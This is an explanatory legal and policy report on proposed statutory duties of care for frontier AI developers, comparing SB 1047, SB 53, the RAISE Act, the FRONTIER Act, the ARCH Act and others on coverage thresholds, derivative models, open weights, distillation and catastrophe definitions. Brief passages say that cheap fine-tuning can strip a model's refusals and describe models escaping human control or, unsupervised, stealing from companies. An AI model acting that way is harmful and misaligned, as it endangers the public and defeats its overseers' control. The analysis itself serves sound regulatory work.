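# Legislating a duty of care for frontier AI developers

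## What a statutory duty of care is and who has proposed one for AI

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. In the United States it comes mostly from tort law, the branch of civil law that lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Judges have built most of that law case by case. A statutory duty of care is one that a legislature has written into an act. Since 2023, members of Congress and of several state legislatures have proposed such a duty, or something close to it, for the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They mainly worry about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction. As of December 2026, Congress had not enacted such a duty. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the best-known state bill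 to contain one, in 2024.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when one has a duty to do so. *Abusing “Duty”* (Esper and Keating, 2006), a study of how California courts handle duty, lists what a plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, actual and proximate cause, and injury. Fathom, a group that promotes independent expert checks on AI companies, illustrates breach by noting that driving at night is risky but not in itself negligent, while driving at night far above the speed limit on a winding residential road could well be.

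When a speeding driver hits a cyclist at night, duty is easy to establish because drivers owe care to other people on the road. The driver breached that duty if they fell short of what a reasonable driver would have done on that road in the dark. Courts decide this by looking at how likely and how severe the harm was, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Causation has two parts. The cyclist must show that the speeding was the actual cause, meaning she would have escaped had the driver kept to a sensible speed. If she swerved out so late that a careful driver would have hit her too, the speeding was not the actual cause. It must also be the proximate cause, which excludes consequences too remote from the carelessness. The driver would probably not be liable, for example, for harm caused by lightning striking the ambulance on the way to hospital. Finally, the cyclist must have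 been injured. A driver who speeds down the same road without hitting anyone owes no compensation, however dangerous the driving was.

A judge decides whether a duty of care exists and what general standard it sets. The jury decides whether the defendant met that standard when reasonable people could disagree about the answer. In most physical injury cases, the judge has little to decide about duty because courts presume a general duty of reasonable care. California's civil code has included such a duty since 1872, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court has even declared that "everyone has a duty of care to the whole world".

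Nineteenth-century courts generally held that a seller of goods owed no duty to people with whom it had no contract, which left most victims of a dangerous product with nobody to sue. Esper and Keating credit much of the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision about a car manufacturer. After it, reasonably foreseeable physical harm was enough to create a duty. They also complain that California's courts have been moving back toward the older approach, ruling in a growing number of cases that the defendant owed no duty at all.

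### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence requires fault, whereas under strict liability a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability for a small set of activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. For example, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every known precaution.

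Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. If the car hit the cyclist because its brakes failed, she could sue the manufacturer as well as the driver. The standard depends on the type of defect. Liability is strict when a single unit left the factory faulty. For a bad design or a missing warning, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

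AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. According to Fathom, courts often apply the stricter standard to mass-produced tangible goods and generally apply negligence to intangible services, and many have recently used negligence for claims about apps and algorithms. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son's dependence on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, yet according to Reason (2025) it would make developers liable for harm that follows from "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is the language of negligence.

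### What a legislature adds

Tort law would make a driver who injures a cyclist by driving too fast pay compensation even if no legislature had set a speed limit. A speed limit replaces arguments about what speed was reasonable with a number, and it lets police fine drivers who have hit no one. The drafter of an AI statute can likewise choose to specify what counts as reasonable care, to allow penalties when no one has been harmed, or both.

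A statute can settle that the duty exists. This may add little for a California company whose model foreseeably causes physical injury, given the 1872 provision. It would add more where courts have traditionally hesitated to find a duty, as when a stranger deliberately misuses what the defendant made, or when the loss is purely financial. A statute can also define what the duty requires, by listing the tests, security measures and safety plans that count as care, or it can let the courts decide what is "reasonable".

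A statutory duty of care can make a public official responsible for enforcement. In September 2026 three senators were negotiating such a bill, and Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported for Reuters that it might empower the commerce secretary to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A statutory duty can also penalize carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone, which tort law cannot do because it requires an injury.

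A bill can have some of these features without the others, and people often use the phrase "duty of care" without distinguishing them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, provides for public enforcement and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no general duty of care. The AI LEAD Act relies on the right to sue. Some bills mention care without requiring it. The findings of SB 3261, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk. The same passage gives the bill's aim as transparency, and a finding of this kind does not by itself create an obligation.

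### Frontier models, training compute and fine-tuning

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Several bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years.

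A frontier model usually means one of the most capable models at a given time. A statute needs a measurable definition, so the FRONTIER Act defines the term as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later substantial modification.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, to improve its performance on a task or change how it responds. It costs far less than the original training. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can fine-tune it to remove safeguards, so drafters of a duty of care must decide who should be responsible for the altered model.

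### The case for codifying, and the case for the courts

Supporters of a statute can make three arguments. The first is that there is little law on AI liability. Fathom calls the precedents "relatively thin" and describes a juror who has to decide whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed. Even a correct verdict would give other companies little guidance. The second is that damages discourage carelessness only up to the amount a defendant can pay. The FRONTIER Act defines a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The largest developers could pay a judgment of that size, but nobody could pay for a pandemic, and damages cannot compensate the dead in either case. The third is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else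 does, because they run the tests and see the failures before release, while an injured outsider may never learn what went wrong. This third argument seems the strongest for giving an official the power to demand evidence early, because it holds even if the courts eventually work out a clear standard.

Those who would leave the duty to the courts can argue that it already exists. If foreseeable physical harm is enough to create it, as Esper and Keating maintain, then a statute imposing it on AI developers repeats existing law. The statute may also narrow the duty by accident, because a judge could read its thresholds as a sign that developers below them owe no duty. Reasonable care is also more adaptable, since a jury can consider what a firm knew and what its competitors were doing at the time, whereas a list of precautions written in 2026 may be out of date by 2028. Despite its doubts about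 hindsight, Fathom accepts that deciding case by case can be "very appropriate", and warns that a reasonable-care rule could hold back innovation without making society much safer.

How far a statute avoids the problems of litigation depends on how it defines "reasonable". An act that requires only "reasonable care" may let an official step in earlier, but if a dispute goes to trial, non-experts will still be judging old decisions. The Senate negotiators had made little apparent progress on a definition in September 2026, and Rozen could not determine what would qualify as reasonable care.

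### The main proposals to December 2026

So far, AI legislation has come mainly from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones, close to what companies already do, became law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list dated 3 August, showed one enacted federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

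Pressure on Congress grew in the autumn. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But President Trump said that week that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

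The list below includes the transparency and testing bills that compete with a duty of care, as well as those that contain one.

- September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley published a Senate framework for licensing AI developers and letting injured people sue them (outline only).
- April 2024: Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed federal oversight of models that could help produce weapons of mass destruction (outline only).
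- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom rejected California's SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care against catastrophic harm (vetoed).
- September 2025: Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks (law).
- September 2025: Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, on liability for AI as a product (pending).
- September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make federal testing compulsory above a compute threshold, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (pending).
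- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, a close relative of SB 53 (law).
- March 2026: Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, which would put a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (discussion draft).
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws (discussion draft).
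- Mid-2026: Illinois adopted SB 315, which like its California and New York counterparts centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out (law).
- July 2026: Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records (pending; Trahan has since issued a revised version).
- September 2026: Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, in the account of Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*; by the end of the month the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (no published text).
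- October 2026: Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards and continuous testing, without legislative text, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) (outline only).
- October 2026: A House Democrat floated a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (draft).
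- December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, under which advanced models would need approval before release (pending).
- December 2026: Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank as the strongest of the current federal bills, and which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (discussion draft).

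## Which developers and models the duty covers

Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, but the sponsors of the AI bills want to bind very few companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses only on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A drafter must therefore turn "the most capable models" into a test that a company can apply to itself, ideally before it spends money on training.

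### Five possible tests

Most of the texts start from training compute, largely because a developer has to reserve its computers in advance and can therefore work out before training whether the law will apply. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run and accepts an error of up to 30%.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, though. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability because one had better data or a better training method. The total also depends on what the developer counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 unpublished training examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count safety testing or failed experiments whose results it discarded. The American definitions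 add fine-tuning to the original training run but don't list what to count in similar detail, so two honest companies could report different totals for the same work.

SB 1047 added training cost as a second test. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A cost floor reassures startups and university groups because they would know if they were spending that much on computing. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the one thing to know about the bill was that developers below the dollar figures owed almost nothing, and that only a new law could change this. But because a model had to meet both tests, the cost floor could only narrow coverage, and it could not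 bring in models that were cheap to train but turned out to be dangerous.

A revenue test applies to the company instead of the model, and spares small firms the cost of compliance. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included. But a laboratory funded by investors can train a model as dangerous as any other while selling very little. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses this by also counting what a company has spent on AI development over the past 36 months. Its upper tiers require both revenue and spending, however, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with companies that had barely crossed the compute threshold. Dropping the revenue requirement would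 close that gap.

Legislators mostly fear what a model can do, so measured capability is the criterion closest to their concern. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, uses it in a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), which would impose strict liability instead of a duty of care. The bill covers a model that works across at least two domains of human cognitive activity and can cause a catastrophe as the bill defines one. This definition includes small but dangerous models. But a developer cannot know whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers tried. The clearest proof of the capability would be a catastrophe the model had already caused. Finding out this late is tolerable in a liability statute, where people sue after the harm,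 but it would work badly in a statute that requires precautions before training.

Finally, an agency can designate models one by one. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can also exempt models. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the safeguards it has added do not count in its favour. Designation is useful for the occasional model that a numerical threshold misclassifies. However, the agency must know the model exists and have the staff to assess it, and it may not decide until after the model's release.

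The table gives the thresholds in each text. The FRONTIER Act figures are those of the bill as introduced in July 2026.

| Text | Models covered | Developers covered | When a modifier becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Whoever performed the initial training | At least 3×10^25 further operations, costing more than $10 million |
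| SB 53 (law) | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | Anyone who trains such a model; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No separate figure |
| RAISE Act (law) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with an exemption for academic research at New York universities | No separate figure |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | *Frontier:* anyone who trains such a model. *Large:* over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months. *Very large:* over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | No separate figure |
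| ARCH Act (model bill) | Works across two or more domains and could cause catastrophic harm | Anyone who has conducted a training run above 10^26 operations (a figure in brackets, for each state to settle) | Only if the modifier has itself conducted a run of that size |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | General-purpose: above 10^23 operations. "Systemic risk": presumed above 10^25, or by designation | Whoever places the model on the EU market | Modification uses more than a third of the original training compute |

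### Who answers for a derivative model

A derivative model is a copy, fine-tuned version or other modification of an existing model. If a derivative model causes harm, the statute could assign responsibility to the original developer, the firm that modified the model, or both.

SB 1047 assigned responsibility for fine-tuned models by the size of the investment in fine-tuning. A firm that used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. A smaller fine-tuner had no such duties. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This division is sensible in most cases, because the original developer created most of the capability and a small fine-tuner may have nobody qualified to test for it.

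Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative left out inexpensive fine-tunes. It covered unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost *above* $10 million. A fine-tune costing $50,000 fits none of these categories. The omission was probably a mistake, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. An earlier version analysed by the California State Assembly had no $10 million figure in its fine-tuning threshold, and the drafters may have added the figure to both definitions without noticing the effect. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because its duty also covered harm that the base model had "materially enabled". A later bill that reuses the text could close the gap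 by counting as a derivative any fine-tune that misses at least one of the two figures.

Under the EU rule, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission prefers a proportion to a fixed number because the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed number would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The firm has to document only its changes, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, it must also assess and reduce the new model's risks.

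The Commission reasons that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is close to how negligence law assigns responsibility. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the guidelines are not legally binding, although they will guide enforcement.

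SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers' own models, and neither assigns responsibility for other people's versions of those models. The replacement text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* merely preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

The ARCH Act comes closest to holding both parties responsible. It makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. But a firm that has never conducted a training run above 10^26 operations is exempt, even if its own modification made the model dangerous. That firm could still be liable under other law, but under the Act the original developer would pay and could not use a contract to make the smaller firm reimburse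 it.

A duty of care can divide responsibility between a model's original developer and whoever modifies it, because the duty depends on what each of them did. The original developer can answer for the modifications it should have foreseen, and the modifier for the changes it made, without either having to guarantee the other's conduct.

### Open-weight release

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

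The texts treat open-weight models differently. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut down the copies of its models that it controlled, but not those that other people had downloaded. The duty to take reasonable care before release still applied. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights is an example of a "substantial modification" when it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, charge nothing for the model and do not restrict it to research or non-commercial use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The ARCH Act would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the released model, or by anything derived from it, for five years.

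Open-source developers object that rules like these make them responsible for what strangers do with their models. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but an open-weight developer has deliberately given up that control. Open-source developers argue that if they must answer for every later version, the only safe course is not to publish. Researchers would then be unable to study models directly, and smaller firms would have to rent them from a few large companies. The European Commission accepts part of this argument and cites open models' contribution to research and economic growth as a reason for its exemption.

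The usual reply is that a duty of care applies to the decision to release, which the developer does control. Before publication, it can fine-tune its own model toward harmful uses and see how dangerous the result is. If the result is no more useful to a bioterrorist than what is already on the internet, releasing the model is unlikely to be careless. SB 1047 expressly excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Because release is irreversible, the developer also has reason to take more care beforehand, just as a manufacturer would test a product more thoroughly if it could never recall it.

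This reply does not remove the objection in the hardest cases. If a model has a dangerous capability and people can easily strip out its safeguards, reasonable care may well require keeping the weights private. The duty would then effectively ban open release of that model. Whether such a ban is justified depends on how dangerous the model is and how much good the release would do, neither of which can be determined from a compute threshold.

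### Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so thresholds based on the size of a modification are badly suited to the problem. A fine-tune that removes every refusal may cost a few hundred dollars and fall far below both SB 1047's threshold of 3×10^25 operations and the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

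SB 1047 addressed this through the original developer's duties. Its definition of a modification included removing safeguards, and the developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests accounted for the risks of later modifications, so testing the model only with its safeguards in place was not enough. The EU guidelines leave slightly more room to pursue the modifier. Their underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute threshold is only "indicative". The Commission could perhaps argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model meets that test however little compute it used, but the guidelines do not commit it to doing so.

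Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, so the company keeps control of the weights. The Commission suggests that this control may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. A company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data and test the result, so a court could reasonably expect more of it than of a developer whose weights are already public.

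None of the thresholds covers a person who deliberately strips the safeguards from a powerful model and then distributes it. A drafter who wants to cover that person needs a rule that applies to the act itself, with no minimum compute requirement.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. The new model has its own weights but can gain much of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. A competitor may be able to distill a model through ordinary paid access, without seeing the original weights.

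Distillation is the easiest way to avoid a compute threshold. SB 1047 defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a distilled model is not obviously a copy. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run and later modifications, but a distilled model has its own original training run. The EU guidelines expressly let developers leave out the compute used to train the parent model, though they must count the compute used to generate unpublished training examples.

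The ARCH Act is the exception because it names distillation in its definition of the chain of development, so the developer of the parent model could be liable for the distilled one. That seems fair if the developer distilled the model itself or sold permission to do so, but it is harder to defend if a competitor distilled the model secretly and against the terms of service. The bill excludes contributions too remote to be a proximate cause, which might protect the parent's developer, but a court would have to decide. Under a duty of care, the developer would be responsible only for failing to take reasonable steps against copying, such as watching for customers who request enormous quantities of output.

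### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model, but the developer never chose to release them. SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable cybersecurity in place before training began, including against sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. A stolen copy would also have counted as a derivative of the model, because the bill's definition included unmodified copies. The developer would have been in breach if its security was careless, but not merely because a theft occurred.

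SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but under either law a theft is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, which makes more sense, since the authorities would want to know about a theft before anyone uses the model. The ARCH Act would impose strict liability, so good security would be no defence. Its five-year limit applies to releases, and it has no equivalent for thefts, so a developer whose weights were stolen could conceivably remain liable for longer than one that published them.

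### One base model and two descendants

An example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose computing costs $1 million per 10^24 operations, the price at which SB 1047's two main thresholds coincide. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years trains a base model with 1.2×10^26 operations, for $120 million. A startup with $60 million in annual revenue fine-tunes the base model with 2×10^25 operations, for $20 million. A third firm distills the base model into a small model with 10^24 operations, for $1 million. Neither smaller firm has trained a frontier model before, and all three sell in California and the EU.

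**The base model** is covered by all of these measures, provided, in the ARCH Act's case, that it could cause a catastrophe. It meets both of SB 1047's tests, its developer is "large" under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and its training compute is twelve times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

**The fine-tuned model** divides the texts:

- Under SB 1047, the startup falls short of 3×10^25 operations and owes nothing. The original developer must take reasonable care over the startup's version as well as its own.
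- Under SB 53, the answer depends on whose compute counts. The two rounds of training add up to 1.4×10^26 operations, which would make the startup a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and the startup used only 2×10^25. The narrower reading seems better. The FRONTIER Act omits those words, which leaves more room for the broader one.
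- Under the EU guidelines, the startup would have to exceed 4×10^25 operations, a third of the original, so it is not responsible as a provider. If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the startup cannot estimate it, however, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24. The startup is six times over that figure, and takes on the duties for a systemic-risk model because of another company's silence.
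- Under the ARCH Act, the startup is exempt and the original developer is strictly liable.

**The distilled model** falls outside SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. In the EU it counts as a general-purpose model because its training used more than 10^23 operations. The firm that made it therefore has basic documentation and copyright duties, but it doesn't have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model. Only the ARCH Act would create liability for a catastrophe, and that liability would fall on the developer of the base model rather than the firm that made the copy.

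The US thresholds work poorly if the distilled model can do nearly everything the base model can, because both models pose a similar danger to the public and the thresholds cover only one of them.

### Why fixed thresholds age

The distilled model is an early example of a more general problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, and compute keeps getting cheaper. The European Commission gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of advances that could make new thresholds necessary.

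Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year. A capability that required 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 10^25 in 2026, well below every American threshold.

Cheaper computing also creates the opposite error. More companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the threshold gradually covers firms that are far from the frontier. SB 1047's cost floor would have corrected for this automatically. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy 2×10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.5×10^26 would no longer be covered. But the cost floor would also have left increasingly capable models uncovered as they became cheaper to train.

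Legislators have tried several ways of keeping the thresholds current. From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the compute thresholds but not the dollar figures, so the agency could not have extended the duty to a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that it was covered, and whether outsiders could check. Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. The law also includes a finding that smaller companies behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

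The FRONTIER Act provides for a federal review of its thresholds every two years, but the official in charge may only increase them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the official set each threshold to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. These algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The limit protects companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but it leaves Congress as the only body able to respond if a dangerous model appears below 10^26.

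The EU has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can change the compute threshold or add other indicators without a new act of parliament, and the definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. Even so, the EU has not moved quickly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes a Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

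Changing the compute threshold cannot correct both errors, because lowering it brings in more ordinary models and raising it misses more dangerous ones. An American drafter would do better to keep compute as a first screen, because companies can apply it before training, and to let an agency add a smaller model or exempt a larger one based on evidence of what it can do. Developers would then be less certain whether the duty covers their models. A notice period before a designation takes effect would restore some of that certainty, except where the model is already public.

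## Which harms the duty covers

Tort law sets no minimum size of injury. A careless driver must pay for a cyclist's broken wrist as well as for her death. Some AI bills depart from this by limiting the developer's duty to catastrophes, while others extend it to any harm the developer could reasonably foresee. A duty limited to catastrophes would not help the parents now suing AI companies over a child's suicide.

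### How the bills define a catastrophe

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care covered "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed three kinds of event and a catch-all for others of comparable severity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead define "catastrophic risk". Neither law imposes a general duty of care, and both use the definition to set which dangers a developer must assess and report. A drafter could easily use the same definition in a duty of care.

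By contrast, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), uses its definition to identify the disasters for which a developer would usually not be liable if it had published its safety plans. OpenAI disowned that protection in May 2026, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee a week later.

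| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and RAISE Act (law) | Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least $1 billion in damage to property rights |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use, if it causes mass casualties | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Creation or use |
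| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its "precise instructions" | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Only if the model acts without meaningful human intervention |
| Other conduct by the model | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; escape from human control | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or negligence |
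| Must be a single incident | No | Yes | No |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that threshold with the definition in California's SB 53.

The thresholds leave some cases unclear and can exclude large losses. SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether a poisoning that injured 40 people qualified. Under SB 53 it clearly would not. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose copies of a model, acting without supervision, steal $20 million from each of 100 companies over a year. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft is a separate incident, none is a catastrophe under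 SB 53. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage, which excludes what might be a victim's largest loss.

Accidents fit these definitions badly. If a model running a chemical plant carelessly lets gas escape and 200 people die, it has not done anything like murder, assault, extortion or theft, and it has not escaped anyone's control. SB 53 would probably not cover the deaths. SB 1047 might have, if a human operator who did the same thing would have been guilty of a crime of gross negligence. Criminal law gave the drafters a convenient list of serious wrongs, but most crimes depend on the offender's state of mind, and courts have little experience deciding what a program intended.

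### Enabling, public information and other people's crimes

Several qualifying phrases limit the duty as much as the numbers do. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", and SB 53's test is whether the developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to it. Neither defines "materially". A chatbot gives no material help to a chemist who already knows how to make a nerve agent and asks it to tidy up his notes, but it does materially help a novice whom it guides through every failed step. The difficult case is a trained biologist who could have succeeded alone but finishes six months sooner with the model's help. A drafter could make the result more predictable by telling courts to consider how much skill and time the model saved the attacker.

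Both California texts also exclude harm from publicly available information. Under SB 1047, information counted as public if an ordinary person could find it, so a fact published only in a specialist journal might still have counted against the developer. SB 53 instead requires the information to be public "in a substantially similar form". This wording deals better with a model that combines harmless-looking facts from 40 papers into a working plan, because the plan itself is not public. SB 53 also prevents a developer from citing another company's general-purpose model as the alternative source. SB 1047 would have allowed this if the other model was too small for the bill to cover, which could have weakened the duty as small models improved.

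Many of the disasters that legislators fear involve a terrorist or a hacker, which raises the question of whether the developer's duty covers crimes committed by someone else. SB 1047 extended the duty to foreseeable misuse by including harms that a model "materially enabled". SB 53 takes this approach for weapons but not for hacking. If a criminal directs the model throughout a cyberattack, the attack falls outside SB 53's definition however much damage it does. That seems a mistake in a definition meant to capture the risks of AI, since a hacker with a very capable assistant may be as dangerous as an assistant acting alone.

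The Trump administration would protect developers further. Its March 2026 policy framework urges Congress to bar states from penalizing developers for third parties' unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). If Congress did so, a state duty modelled on SB 1047 would lose most of its purpose, though Congress could still impose a federal duty that covers misuse.

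### Senator Blackburn's draft, clause by clause

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, takes the broader approach. Section 101 of the 291-page draft sets out the duty of care in one sentence, and each part of that sentence raises a question.

Section 101 places the duty on "each developer" of an AI chatbot, with no minimum for compute or revenue. A chatbot is software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that its maker did not fully write in advance. The definition excludes programs that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as an airline's booking assistant. Section 101 would also not cover a protein-design model that cannot hold a conversation, even if the model were dangerous. The draft does not define "developer" for this purpose, so if a startup builds a companion app on a larger company's model, it is unclear whether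 the startup, the larger company, or both owe the duty. The official summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes a duty on "AI developers" and their "AI platforms", which is broader than the text.

Section 101 requires the developer to prevent and mitigate harms "to users of such chatbot". The duty covers adults as well as children, although Blackburn's office presents it as a protection for children. It does not cover non-users, so if a chatbot encourages a user to attack his neighbour, the section gives the developer no duty toward the neighbour.

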